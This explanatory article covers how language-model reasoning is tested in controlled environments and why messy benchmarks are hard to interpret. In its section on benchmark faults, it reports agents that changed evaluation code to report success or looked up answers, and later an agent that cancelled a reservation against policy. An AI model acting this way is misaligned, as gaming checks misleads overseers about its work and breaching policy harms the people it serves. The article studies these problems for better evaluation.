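# Controlled, simplified task environments for evaluating language-model reasoning, and what they leave out

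## What is a controlled task environment, and what does it simplify?

A controlled task environment is a small artificial setting in which researchers test how well a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text) can reason. The setting may be a puzzle, a game, a grid of rooms or a simulated shop. The researchers write its rules, so they know the result of every action and the right answer, and they can repeat a test with one thing changed. This makes a failure easier to explain. Psychologists studied people in such settings long before language models existed, and artificial intelligence researchers took up the method around 1970. These settings leave out much of what a model encounters in practical use, and researchers have long disagreed about how much that matters.

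Suppose a model has to solve a logic grid, sometimes called a zebra puzzle. Four neighbours live in houses of different colours and keep different pets, and the model has to work out each neighbour's house colour and pet. It may ask yes-or-no questions, such as whether Anna lives in the red house. A small program answers each question truthfully and compares the model's completed grid with the solution.

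Now suppose the same model works for a mail-order company. A customer complains that half an order never came. Two old emails give different figures for how many chairs the customer wanted, the database lists the shipment twice with different dates, and a colleague is correcting the customer's record while the model reads it. Nobody has told the model whether to send a refund, send more chairs or just find out what happened.

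### Basic terms

In both cases the model is a *language-model agent*, which means it acts in several steps and sees the result of each action before choosing the next. The *task environment* consists of the test's starting state, the permitted actions, the rules for what follows each action, and the scoring. For the logic grid, these are the hidden solution, the permitted questions, the program that answers them, and the comparison of the model's answer with that solution. An *episode* is one run from the starting state to the end of the test. With the grid, the end comes when the model submits its answer, but the order has no such endpoint because the customer may write again next week.

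*Ground truth* is the correct answer or rule, which the experimenter knows and uses for scoring. The puzzle's author knows it before the episode begins. For the order, perhaps nobody knows it, because the emails and the database are the only evidence of what the customer bought.

A *confounder* is any feature of a test, other than the ability under study, that could explain the result. If the model sends two chairs too many, it may have reasoned badly, but it may also have reasoned well from the wrong email, or the colleague may have changed the record after the model looked. Puzzles have confounders too. In *When high scores don’t mean high intelligence*, Bean, Hafner and colleagues describe a model that is bad at writing JSON, a strict data format common in tests of language models. Such a model could appear incapable of many tasks that have nothing to do with formatting.

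An environment is *controlled* when the experimenter sets its conditions, can vary them one at a time and can reproduce them exactly. Control makes it possible to run an *ablation*, an experiment that removes or adds one factor and holds the rest fixed. *Deployment* is the use of a model for real work, with real data, people and consequences. Controlled environments are often simple, but they don't have to be. A researcher could copy the company's database, freeze its contents, and have a *simulated user* (a program, usually another language model, that plays the person the agent is serving) write the customer's messages. The order task would then be controlled too, though still much messier than the grid.

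### Three simplifications

The logic grid has clean data, meaning that every answer the program gives is true. If the model reaches a false conclusion, the error is therefore in its questions or its inferences. The order has noisy data, meaning that some of it is wrong, missing or out of date, and nothing marks which parts are.

The model is also the only actor in the grid. Nobody else changes the puzzle while the model works, so an experimenter can trace everything that happens in the episode to something the model did, and can replay the episode from any point. The order involves at least three actors, and a replay would not reproduce the colleague's edit at the same moment and in the same way.

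Finally, the grid has a stated goal with a clear end. A program can mark the answer right or wrong without human judgement, and a researcher can count how many more questions the model asked than it needed. The order is an open-ended assignment, so part of the work is deciding what counts as finished.

Each of these simplifications removes something from the test. If the model never receives a false answer, the test can't show whether it would doubt one. If nobody else can change the records, the test can't show whether the model would notice a change, and if the goal is explicit, the model has no reason to ask what the customer wants. But researchers can remove these simplifications one at a time. For example, they could make the answering program give a false answer one time in twenty and leave the rest of the puzzle unchanged, which would show the effect of false answers alone.

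### Four kinds of validity

The terms for judging such tests come from psychology and educational research. Campbell and Stanley distinguished internal from external validity in *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research* (1963), a guide to experiments on teaching, building on Campbell's 1957 article.

*Internal validity* is the degree to which the cause the experimenter names really produced the result. If the model solves fewer grids when the experimenter halves the number of questions it may ask, and nothing else changes, the halving explains the drop. *External validity* is the degree to which a result holds for other tasks, people and conditions. Here, it depends on whether the same model would also handle orders worse if the company limited its database searches.

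Campbell and Stanley considered internal validity the minimum needed to interpret any experiment, and thought the question of external validity could never be completely answered. They also observed that the two are often at odds, because a feature that strengthens one may weaken the other. The logic grid is a clear example. They listed the experimental arrangements themselves as a threat to external validity, since people may respond differently in an experiment than they would outside one. The counterpart in language models is *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is being tested.

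Campbell and Stanley also judged that educational researchers in the 1920s had limited themselves too much by varying one thing at a time, because the effect of one variable can depend on another. The same warning applies to ablations. For example, a few false answers might do little harm to a model working alone but a great deal to one whose colleagues act on what it tells them. Adding false answers in one experiment and colleagues in another would miss this interaction.

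*Construct validity* is how well a test measures the ability it claims to measure. If a model fills in logic grids well mainly because its training text contained thousands of them, a grid score is a poor measure of reasoning. *Predictive validity* is how well test scores forecast performance elsewhere, such as whether the models with the best grid scores also settle the most orders correctly over the following month. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, gave the classic account of construct validity and discussed it alongside predictive validity. They credited the term "construct validity" to an American Psychological Association committee on which both had served.

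A test can have predictive validity even when nobody knows what it measures. In Cronbach and Meehl's example, an employer does not care whether a worker can manipulate blocks, but the score on a block test may predict something the employer does care about. Claiming that a test measures a particular construct needs more evidence. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they learn they have failed an exam (a correlation of 1 would be a perfect match, and 0 none). That correlation is enough to justify using the test to predict sweating. It is not enough to show that the test measures proneness to anxiety, because the test might instead measure academic ambition. A correlation of 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness would support the anxiety interpretation, and negligible correlations with social class and career aims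 would make the ambition interpretation hard to defend.

Reasoning is a construct in this sense, because there is no direct measure of it to check the grid against. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, treats Cronbach and Meehl's approach as the best foundation for claims about what language models can do. A nomological network is a web of lawlike statements that tie an ability to other abilities and to observable behaviour. On this account, a single score, however high, is weak evidence of reasoning unless it rises and falls with the other things that reasoning should affect. This matters in practice because many tests rely on invented tasks. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) and found constructed tasks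 in 40.7% of them and complete real-world tasks in fewer than 10%.

### From Wason's number rule to gridworlds

A well-known early example of a reasoning problem simplified in this way was given to people. In *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, Wason (1960) told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 conformed to a simple rule and asked them to discover it. The students wrote down further sets of three numbers, with a reason for each, and Wason told them whether each set conformed. He asked them to announce a rule only when they felt highly confident. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. One student tried 8 10 12, then 14 16 18, then 20 22 24, then 1 3 5, got a yes each time, and announced that each number is the previous one plus two. She made three more wrong announcements before she found the rule, after 17 minutes.

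Wason had the students keep a written record of every set and its result, because he considered memory an unnecessary variable that might distort the reasoning he wanted to see. There are also infinitely many numbers to choose from, so a student whose rule is too narrow can keep finding confirmations indefinitely. With a fixed display of cards, the student might notice a counterexample without looking for one.

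Only six students got the rule right at the first announcement. They had tried eight sets of numbers on average, against fewer than four for the 22 whose first announcement was wrong, and far more of their sets clashed with their own earlier ideas about the rule. Even in such a simple setting, Wason had to consider another explanation for the errors. Students who knew number-series puzzles, which have one correct continuation, may have assumed that only one rule could fit 2, 4, 6. He allowed that this might explain the 13 students who went wrong once, but it could hardly explain the nine who went wrong twice or more, since their first error had shown them that other rules could fit. He called the task a miniature scientific problem, but pointed out that in real life there is no authority to say whether an inference is right, as there was for his students.

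Ten years later, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) were writing whole programs for small worlds. In *Artificial Intelligence Progress Report*, Minsky and Papert (1972) named their laboratory's two main worlds, one of children's stories and the other the "blocks world". They thought both were better suited to studying common sense than the puzzles and games of earlier work. The best-known blocks-world program, Terry Winograd's SHRDLU, held typed conversations in English about a simulated table with coloured blocks, pyramids and a box, which it could rearrange with a simulated arm.

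In *A Procedural Model of Language Understanding*, Winograd (1973) argued that grammar, meaning and general knowledge work together in real conversation, so it made little sense to isolate one of them. He also could not give a program everything a person knows. He therefore kept all three but limited the subject matter to a small world. Within it, his program SHRDLU could build stacks on request, learn the word "steeple" from a definition, and use its record of subgoals to explain why it had moved a cube.

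The laboratory was frank about how much this depended on the setting. The *Proposal to ARPA for Research on Artificial Intelligence at M.I.T., 1970–1971*, a funding request to the US Defense Department's research agency, includes a SHRDLU dialogue and warns that the program would do worse if the operator changed the subject. The dialogue used most of the program's vocabulary, and the program could not discuss the relations between the faces and edges of its own blocks. Winograd himself made the general point that a program may succeed because its author picked a problem that a simple special-purpose solution can handle.

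Researchers hoped to make such "microworlds" gradually more realistic and then combine them. In *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, a philosopher and an engineer at Berkeley, argued that this could never work. They granted that physicists often proceed this way, from simple isolated systems to larger ones, but held that everyday life has a different structure. Business or the theatre makes sense only against a background of ordinary human concerns, which a microworld leaves out. They concluded that a microworld is not a small piece of the everyday world, and that combining microworlds would not produce that world. They also reported that Winograd had lost faith in the approach.

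Their objection was to a method of building intelligent programs in which researchers write down the knowledge needed for one small domain and then extend it. Much of that objection doesn't apply to language models, which get their knowledge from text about nearly everything and have no trouble when an operator changes the subject. But it still applies to testing. If everyday tasks draw on abilities that a small world never exercises, a perfect score there doesn't show whether a system of any kind has those abilities.

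Small worlds were later used to train and test programs that learn. In a gridworld, an agent moves from square to square on a flat board. MiniGrid, a widely used example, has walls, doors, keys, balls and boxes, and six actions: turn left, turn right, go forward, pick up, drop and open. BabyAI, a platform built on MiniGrid, adds instructions in a small formal subset of English and has been used to study how much practice an agent needs before it can follow them.

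In *LLM-BABYBENCH*, Choukrani, Malek and colleagues (2025) converted BabyAI into text for language models, arguing that richer environments make it hard to isolate reasoning. A model has to predict where a series of actions will leave the agent, plan a route to an object, or break an instruction into subgoals. To get ground truth, they wrote a bot that solves every level they included. They check a model's route by running it in the grid, since more than one route may be correct.

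Prompt format alone can shift a model's score, so when Choukrani and colleagues converted BabyAI for language models, they compared three ways of describing the same grid and kept the one that gave the best results. The agent in the original BabyAI has a limited field of view and must explore, but the language model receives the position of every object at the start, and exploring is no longer one of its possible subgoals. A high score is therefore good evidence that a model can plan a route through a building whose layout it knows, but no evidence about whether it would search behind a closed door for an object it hadn't been told about.

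## Why is it hard to tell from a messy task whether a model reasoned well?

If the mail-order model sends two chairs too many, it may have reasoned badly, but it may also have worked from the wrong email or run into an error in the database search. A test can even fail a correct order if its answer key is wrong. The final score is zero in every case, so it doesn't show the cause. Working out what caused a result is the *attribution problem*. It applies to successes too, since a model can get the right number by luck or by finding the answer key.

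### Two models with the same score

Handling the order takes three stages: obtaining the facts, deducing what the company owes the customer, and executing the decision in the company's systems. The task succeeds only if every stage does. Suppose two models have these success rates, where each rate counts only the cases in which the earlier stages went right:

| | Obtaining facts | Deducing | Executing | Whole task | Deduction alone |
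|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 49% | 60% |
| Model B | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 49% | 90% |

The success rate for the whole task is the product of the three rates, which is 0.486 for both models. Running more orders won't separate them, because their true rates are equal. But if a researcher supplies the facts and asks only for the conclusion, model A scores 60% and model B 90%, and a hundred trials of each are enough to tell them apart. A scorer that rejected one correct result in five would also make both models look weaker than they are, lowering their scores on the whole task to 39%.

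The calculation assumes that a stage's rate stays the same when the researcher removes the other stages, which may be false. Model A might deduce better from a tidy list of facts than from the same facts scattered over twenty emails, so the simplified test would overstate how well it deduces at work. Execution can also help with deduction. If the company's system rejects a shipment of more chairs than the customer paid for, the rejection may prompt the model to reconsider, which can't happen in a test without execution.

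A researcher can check whether the stages are independent by supplying the facts and leaving the rest of the messy task unchanged. If they are, model A should succeed 54% of the time (0.6 × 0.9) and model B 81% (0.9 × 0.9). If the results are far from these figures, the stages affect one another.

### Faults in tools, tasks and scoring

Real benchmarks contain many faults that have nothing to do with the model's reasoning. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, collected cases by reading hundreds of public logs, which record what an agent received, did and submitted. They compared their findings with reports from organisations that test models. They adapted Campbell and Stanley's distinction between threats to internal validity, which make the score a poor guide to the agent's ability, and threats to external validity, which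 make that ability a poor guide to usefulness in practice. They used a separate category, safety, for harmful actions that a correct final result can hide.

Some faults make scores too high. In a set of cybersecurity challenges, agents found the answers in online write-ups. In SWE-bench, where agents must fix bugs in real software projects, some agents could look up a later version of the code in the project's history. Others changed the evaluation code to report success.

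Other faults make scores too low. Kirgis and colleagues report that tool-use errors account for more than half of failed tasks in many agent evaluations. On one cybersecurity test, researchers raised performance by 10% just by installing missing software packages. Because of a scoring bug, HCAST, a collection of software tasks, underestimated the performance of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16%. CORE-Bench, where agents reproduce scientific results, underestimated Claude Opus 4.5 by 17% because its numerical tolerances were too strict.

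An accurate score can also mislead a buyer. Software maintainers would reject about half of the SWE-bench solutions that pass the automatic tests, often because of code quality or project standards. Whether a problem threatens internal or external validity depends on the claim being made. For example, a tight limit on how much text an agent may produce threatens internal validity if the benchmark is presented as a measure of general hacking ability, but external validity if the claim is only about that agent under that limit.

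Kirgis and colleagues then closely examined the airline part of tau-Bench, in which an agent serves a simulated customer, consults a database and has to follow a policy document. They judged 25 of its 50 tasks faulty: nine had answer keys that conflicted with the policy, eight had ambiguous instructions for the simulated customer, and eight had database or grading errors. When they left out the faulty tasks, the share of tasks that an agent solves five times out of five, averaged over 13 models, rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. Both 20.8% of 50 tasks and 40.0% of 25 tasks are about ten tasks, so nearly all the tasks that the models solved consistently were among the 25 not judged faulty.

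The search started from tasks that almost every agent failed, so some of the tasks flagged as faulty may only be difficult. However, the researchers checked every task by hand, and they flagged 20 of the 24 tasks that an Amazon team had flagged in an earlier review. The two reviews still disagreed about nine of the 50 tasks.

### Scorers that disagree

Reasonable ways of scoring the same episode can give opposite verdicts. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) ran 2,160 episodes on the airline and retail tasks of tau2-bench, the successor to tau-Bench, and compared three main scoring methods. Native scoring checks the final database and the required actions against the benchmark's answer key. A model judge, a language model that reads the conversation and the tool calls, returns pass or fail without seeing the key. Companies often rely on such judges because there is no answer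 key for real customers' requests. The third method, a commit-boundary check, compares only whether the task called for a change to the database and whether the agent made one.

Native scoring and the judge agreed on only 56.2% of episodes. Random fluctuation can't explain this, because the judge gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time when it assessed an episode twice. In almost all the disagreements, native scoring failed the episode and the judge passed it. The judge passed 929 of the 1,007 episodes that native scoring failed. The boundary check agreed with native scoring on 76.1% of episodes and with the judge on 78.2%.

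To find out which automatic verdicts were right, Im and a colleague labelled 120 episodes by whether the agent had handled the task correctly, without seeing any of those verdicts. With the episodes weighted to represent the whole set, native scoring agreed with their labels in 81.8% of episodes, the boundary check in 76.6% and the judge in 58.4%. Native scoring failed good work more often than it passed bad work, while nearly all of the judge's errors were passes for bad work.

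In 11 of the labelled episodes, the agent changed the database when it should have refused. In one, it cancelled a reservation against the airline's policy, and the conversation ended politely. The judge passed all 11, but the boundary check caught them. The check's perfect result partly reflects how Im defined this error, since the definition includes an unexpected change to the database. The check is much weaker when the agent should have made a change but made the wrong one. Altogether, the annotators found 53 episodes with a wrong decision about changing data, of which the check caught 24 and native scoring caught 40.

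The main judge was a small model, GPT-4.1-mini. A much stronger one, GPT-5.6 Sol, still passed six of the 11 forbidden changes. When it was also given the policy document, it caught all 11, but it failed 40 of the 55 episodes the annotators considered entirely correct. The annotators also had trouble with the policy. In 65.0% of episodes they initially agreed on whether the agent had complied, and this rose to 74.2% after they settled on a common criterion.

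### Finding the faulty step

Even when an episode is known to have failed, someone still has to find the mistake that caused it. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) treated this as a research problem of its own in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*. They collected 184 failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. They called a mistake decisive if correcting it would turn the failure into a success, provided the rest of the episode went well. When an episode had several decisive mistakes, they looked for the earliest.

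Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the logs and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels. The best automatic methods correctly named the responsible agent 53.5% of the time and the step 14.2% of the time. On the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, accuracy on the step was close to zero. Most of these tests used GPT-4o, now an old model.

Newer models do much better on short records, but long ones remain hard. In *TRAJDEBUG*, Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026) asked seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to find the critical step in failed episodes. The models were right in 42% to 53% of cases on tau2-bench, where records average 29 steps, and in 7% to 17% on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of harder programming tasks with records of about 120 steps. A method that tracks each error through the record raised the SWE-Bench Pro figure to 24%.

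The model's reasoning is hard to judge partly because most mistakes in a failed episode don't matter. The 50 failed records that Qi and colleagues examined closely contained an average of 7.62 errors each, only one of them critical. The agents later repaired 62% of the non-critical errors. If the mail-order model misreads a shipping date and corrects itself two steps later, a reader has to notice both the error and the repair before ruling out the date as the cause of the failure.

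People also disagree about where the critical step is. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LongRCA Bench*, had 22 computer science students label the critical step in failed records that averaged 156 steps. Two students labelling the same record chose the same step 40.3% of the time, and their choices were more than 20 steps apart 38.1% of the time. Qi and colleagues' annotators agreed much better, scoring 0.91 on tau2-bench and 0.67 on SWE-Bench Pro, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Longer records seem to be harder for people too, although the tasks also differ.

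This makes the scores of automatic methods on long records harder to interpret. Zhang, Feng and colleagues had experts settle the students' disagreements to produce the final labels. Judged against those labels, their own method found the exact step in 24.1% of records, compared with 13.2% for the best existing method. Their method reached 30.0% with GPT-5.6 Sol on a smaller sample. In some of the remaining misses, the method may have chosen a step that a careful person would also have chosen.

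Researchers can get undisputed ground truth by causing the failure deliberately. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark Who&When Pro takes successful runs, injects an error at one step, and keeps the run only if the outcome changes to failure. This yielded 12,326 failed runs with a known cause. But injected errors can leave traces that reveal them. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) trained a simple word-counting classifier that processes each step separately, so it can't check a claim against anything earlier in the run. In the two agent systems whose records include the agent's reasoning, it found 95% to 100% of the faulty steps. GPT-4.1, given whole runs from one of these systems, found 58.8%.

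The classifier's advantage did not carry over to natural errors, the ones agents make on their own. On another benchmark, which includes both injected and natural errors, a similar classifier found 65.7% of the injected errors but only 20.0% of the natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48.1% of the injected errors and 54.5% of the natural ones. Xu and Gao note that the two groups also covered different kinds of task, so the origin of the errors may not explain the whole gap. Still, a high score on injected errors is weak evidence that a method can diagnose natural ones.

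### Runs that differ and websites that change

A single failure is also weak evidence because the same model may succeed on the next attempt. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran several combinations of model and supporting software ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a checked version of SWE-bench, and collected 60,000 records. The best and worst of each combination's ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. The variation persisted at temperature 0, where the model should in theory always choose the most likely next word. Two runs on the same task often diverged within the first few per cent of the text, and these small differences grew into different solution strategies.

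The average score doesn't show how much the result on a particular task can vary between attempts. One of the combinations solved 34.4% of the tasks on an average attempt. Given five attempts, it solved 52.9% at least once but only 15.5% every time. So for many tasks, whether a reader sees a success or a failure depends on which run the researcher happened to keep.

More recent models' grades also vary between runs. *EvoWeb* (2026) tests coding agents by having them develop web applications over ten successive requests. Across three runs, the standard deviation of the grade was 0.004 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and about 0.025 for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8. The last two models' grades differed by only 0.001, far too little to rank them.

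The number of runs needed to tell two agents apart depends on how much their performance differs. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had coding agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, and ran each of six pairings of agent and model 52 times. Results varied more between identical runs of a typical pairing than between the averages of the six pairings. A comparison based on three runs of each put the weaker pairing ahead 28% to 44% of the time. They estimated that telling the agents apart would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each. An ablation on a messy task has the same problem. If a researcher removes one suspected cause of failure and the next run succeeds, that single success is weak evidence that the suspected cause was responsible.

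On live websites, the task can change between runs. Kirgis and colleagues report that over half of the tasks in Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark for agents that browse the web, changed in some way within a year. An agent that finds the current price of a product may fail because the answer key contains last spring's price. If two models are tested six months apart, a difference in their scores may come from changes in the websites. Repeating the runs later doesn't solve this unless someone saved the old pages.

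### What a reader can learn from the records

Messy episodes are still worth studying if someone reads the logs. Kirgis and colleagues argue that building better benchmarks would not remove the need for this, because no designer can foresee every shortcut a capable agent will find. They also reject the view that only results matter in the real world, because a benchmark is meant to predict future behaviour, so it matters whether a success would survive a small change in the setting. They concede that reading logs at scale depends on model judges, which are imperfect and can be expensive. But they expect a judge to do better at looking for one specific behaviour than at carrying out the whole task, and they think reading a few logs closely yields more than spending the same money on extra runs.

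A case from Im's study supports them. Some episodes had a safeguard, a second model that checked each proposed database change against a shortened version of the conversation. In one such episode, the agent tried to make a legitimate change to a retail order, and the safeguard rejected it five times, mostly because it could not confirm the order's status. The status appeared at character 950 of a database result, but the shortened version kept only the first 800 characters. The episode ended without the change, and native scoring counted it as a failure. From the score alone, the agent seems to have been unable to handle the order. Im found the defect by following the sequence of events, but did not measure how many other failures it caused.

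Records can be useful even when the diagnosis of each failure is unreliable. On the logs from one multi-agent system, all three methods that Zhang, Yin and colleagues tested correctly identified the agent that made decisive errors most often, which is frequently what a developer needs to know first. Qi and colleagues turned the diagnosis of each failed episode into advice for a second attempt, and success improved by 10.8% on average.

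Logs are the best evidence for faults that a reader can verify directly, such as a missing package or a truncated message. It is harder to show that a model failed *because* it misread an email, since the misreading may have made no difference. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that someone labeling a failure from a finished record can't distinguish its cause from something that merely occurred alongside it. They want researchers to restore the environment to a point in the middle of the episode, change one thing in the history the agent sees, and let it continue. For the order, that would mean going back to just before the decision, correcting the figure in the misleading email, and checking over repeated runs whether the extra chairs still go out.

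Such a rerun is reliable only if the original state is restored accurately. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment whose tools fail at random, then continued from each using a fixed series of actions instead of a language model. Copies restored from the same state always behaved the same way, but they departed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states omitted the current position in the sequence of random numbers that decided which tool calls failed. Once the researchers saved that as well, every copy matched the original. They could do this because the whole environment was a program under their control, which is not true of a live website or of a colleague editing the customer's record.

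## How can an environment separate gathering information from reasoning about it?

Supplying the facts showed a difference between the two models that each completed 49% of the mail-order company's orders, but it also spared them from deciding what to look for, which requires reasoning too. Some researchers have built environments in which a model must gather the facts itself, while a program works out exactly what those facts imply. If the model's answer is wrong, the researchers can check whether it had enough information to find the right one.

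### A logic grid with missing clues

In *ZebraArena*, Zhao, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) take a logic grid with exactly one solution and withhold some of its clues. The remaining clues fit several solutions, so the model has to ask questions. It can ask about a fact, such as whether the cat lives in house 1, or about a relation, such as whether Ben lives directly to the left of Clara. An *oracle*, a program that has the solution, answers yes or no without error. It rejects questions in the wrong format, which the researchers count separately from valid but useless questions.

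A grid with N houses and M attributes (names, colours, pets and so on) has (N!)^M possible assignments before any clues, where N! is the number of ways to arrange N values among N houses. With three houses and three attributes, each attribute has six arrangements, so there are 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 assignments. S(C) is the number of assignments that fit a set of clues and answers C. Since the oracle is always right, S(C) never rises, and a model can be certain of the solution once S(C) reaches 1. The *information gain* from a clue or answer is the logarithm of S(C) before it minus the logarithm after it. With base-2 logarithms, the gain is measured in bits, and a gain of one bit halves the number of possible assignments.

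Suppose Anna, Ben and Clara live in a red, a green and a blue house and keep a cat, a dog and a fish. Five clues are enough to solve the puzzle:

| Clue | Assignments left | Information gain |
|---|---|---|
| (none) | 216 | |
| Anna lives in house 1 | 72 | 1.58 bits |
| Ben lives in the red house | 24 | 1.58 bits |
| The dog lives in the blue house | 8 | 1.58 bits |
| Ben lives directly to the left of Clara | 4 | 1 bit |
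| The cat lives in house 1 | 1 | 2 bits |

The first clue reduces the possible arrangements of the names from six to two, which cuts the number of possible assignments from 216 to 72. The second clue does the same for the colours, and the third for the pets. The fourth puts Ben in house 2 and Clara in house 3. House 2 is then red, and the dog lives in the blue house, which is either 1 or 3. The cat and the fish can occupy the other two houses in either order, so four assignments remain. If the cat lives in house 1, the dog must live in house 3, so house 3 is blue and the fish lives with Ben.

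The benchmark has more than 2,000 puzzles in three sizes. Small puzzles lack one or two clues, medium ones up to four and large ones up to six. Zhao and colleagues write K* for the number of missing clues and treat it as the smallest number of questions that can solve the puzzle. If a model asks T questions, its *inefficiency ratio* is T/K*, so a ratio of 2 means the model asked twice as many questions as the stated optimum. They count a question as *effective* if its answer rules out at least one remaining assignment.

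### Too few questions and too many

OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 98% to 100% of the medium puzzles, depending on how many clues were missing. It asked 70% to 270% more questions than the optimum according to the paper's summary, or 145% to 274% more according to the detailed results for when both kinds of question were available. GPT-5 solved 93% to 100% of the large puzzles, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 82% with one clue missing to 22% with six missing. These results are too far apart to support the summary's single figure of only 60% accuracy for both models on hard puzzles. Newer models have since replaced both, and published ZebraArena scores seem to cover only this older generation.

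The original puzzles, with all their clues, roughly measure deduction alone. Zhao and colleagues took them from *ZebraLogic*, a benchmark on which accuracy fell sharply as the puzzles grew. Models have improved since then, and LLM Stats' *ZebraLogic Leaderboard* lists a score of 95.0% for a version of Qwen3-235B, an open model from Alibaba. In ZebraArena, Qwen3-235B solved 52% to 81% of medium and large puzzles. The mix of puzzle sizes differs between the two results, and the model versions may too, but the gap suggests that the missing clues caused much of the difficulty.

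Many weaker models stopped asking questions too soon. On large puzzles with six missing clues, Gemini 2.5 Pro asked fewer than six valid questions 37% of the time. The reported accuracies imply that it solved none of the puzzles where it asked too few questions and about a third of the rest. Zhao and colleagues conclude that many failures start with gathering too little information and are not just errors of deduction.

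A correct answer can also hide a failure to gather information. On small puzzles with one missing clue, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B asked no valid question 46% of the time. Judging from the figures, it still gave the right answer in about 47% of those cases, roughly the rate expected from guessing at random between two remaining solutions. Scoring only the final grid would count these correct guesses as successful reasoning.

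### Is K* really the minimum?

The efficiency results depend on K*, which the appendix shows is only a count of missing clues. Zhao and colleagues call K* a lower bound on the number of questions, but a simple analysis, not in their paper, shows that it can be too low or too high.

Withholding only the last clue from the puzzle above makes K* equal to 1 and leaves four solutions. No yes-or-no question is certain to leave fewer than two. The model could ask whether house 1 is blue, which leaves two solutions whatever the answer, and then ask where the cat lives to decide between them. If the four solutions are equally likely, asking first whether the cat lives in house 1 finds the solution one time in four but otherwise leaves three, so this strategy takes 2.25 questions on average. The best possible average is two, so a perfect solver would have an inefficiency ratio of 2, or 100% more questions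 than the supposed optimum.

The missing clue would give the model enough information to solve the problem, but the model isn't told which fact is missing, and the oracle only confirms or denies a guess.

Three weaker clues could replace the last one: the fish isn't in house 1, the fish isn't in house 3, and the cat isn't in house 3. Each excludes exactly one of the three wrong solutions. If all three are missing, K* is 3, but the same four solutions remain and the same two questions identify the correct one. So K* depends on how the puzzle's author happened to divide the information into clues.

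A better measure starts from the number of remaining solutions. *Investigating Advanced Reasoning of Large Language Models via Black-Box Environment Interaction* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a general formula for tasks in which a model must identify something hidden by asking about it. If there are H possibilities and each reply can take one of Y forms, the worst case requires at least log H / log Y questions, rounded up. For four solutions and yes-or-no replies, the minimum is two questions. Zhao and colleagues could apply the formula to every puzzle, because their software already counts the remaining solutions.

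Even this bound can be too low, since the rules may not permit a question that splits the possibilities evenly. One of Yin and colleagues' examples is a version of the word game Wordle with about 5,000 eight-letter words. Each guess can produce 6,561 patterns of feedback, so the formula gives a minimum of one guess. They estimate that the worst case actually requires two or three.

The ZebraArena results also suggest that K* is usually too low. GPT-5 asked about 1.3 effective questions per missing clue on small puzzles, 1.9 on medium ones and 2.2 on large ones. The smaller GPT-5-mini asked far fewer questions in total, but almost the same number of effective questions per missing clue. Larger puzzles probably leave more solutions open for each missing clue, so a model's inefficiency ratio would rise with puzzle size even if its questions were just as good.

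GPT-5 wasted questions, though fewer than the ratio implies. On medium puzzles with four missing clues, it asked an average of 14.9 questions, of which 7.4 were effective. That is about 270% more than K*, but only about 100% more than the number of effective questions. The second figure is also only an estimate of the waste, because an effective question may rule out just one solution when a better one would have ruled out half.

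Another experiment shows that GPT-5 could avoid most of the waste. Zhao and colleagues told the models that they had a budget of K* questions, but did not stop them from exceeding it. With four clues missing, GPT-5 cut its questions from 14.9 to 7.5, nearly all of them effective, and still solved 97.7% of the puzzles, partly because it exceeded the budget. Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed within the budget, asking 3.4 questions on average, and its accuracy fell from 65.9% to 12.1%. Zhao and colleagues attribute such drops to models spending early questions on unhelpful information, and describe a wider "budget anxiety". But if four questions are often too few, even a perfect planner that obeyed the instruction would often fail.

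A model can also lower its inefficiency ratio by giving up. On large puzzles with six missing clues, GPT-OSS-120B solved 17% with a ratio of 1.5, while GPT-5 solved all of them with a ratio of 4.4. Yin and colleagues avoid this problem by dividing the theoretical minimum number of questions by the number asked and scoring every failure as zero.

A low K* also distorts the diagnosis of failures, because a model can ask K* valid questions and still lack the information it needs. On those same large puzzles, GPT-5 needed about 13 effective questions and Gemini 2.5 Pro asked about seven. Many of Gemini's failures may therefore be failures to gather information, even when it asked six or more questions. The value of S(C) when the model submits its answer would distinguish these failures from errors in reasoning. If several solutions remain, the model stopped too early, but if only one remains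 and the answer is wrong, the model had enough information and made a mistake in deduction.

### New puzzles and memorised answers

A researcher also has to rule out that a model remembers the solution. The usual safeguard is *procedural generation*, in which a program builds new puzzles from rules and random choices. *MultiZebraLogic* (Bruun and Smart, 2025) generates logic grids in several languages, themes and sizes, with 14 types of clue and eight types of red herring, or uninformative clue. A program can produce as many puzzles as a researcher needs, with their solutions, and can adjust the difficulty to the model.

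ZebraArena can generate puzzles this way, but the published results use existing puzzles from *ZebraLogic*. Withholding clues doesn't change a puzzle's solution, so a model that had memorised the solution would not need to ask anything. GPT-5 showed little sign of this. On large puzzles with one missing clue, it answered without asking a valid question in only 5.9% of cases, and the figures imply that about a third of those answers were right.

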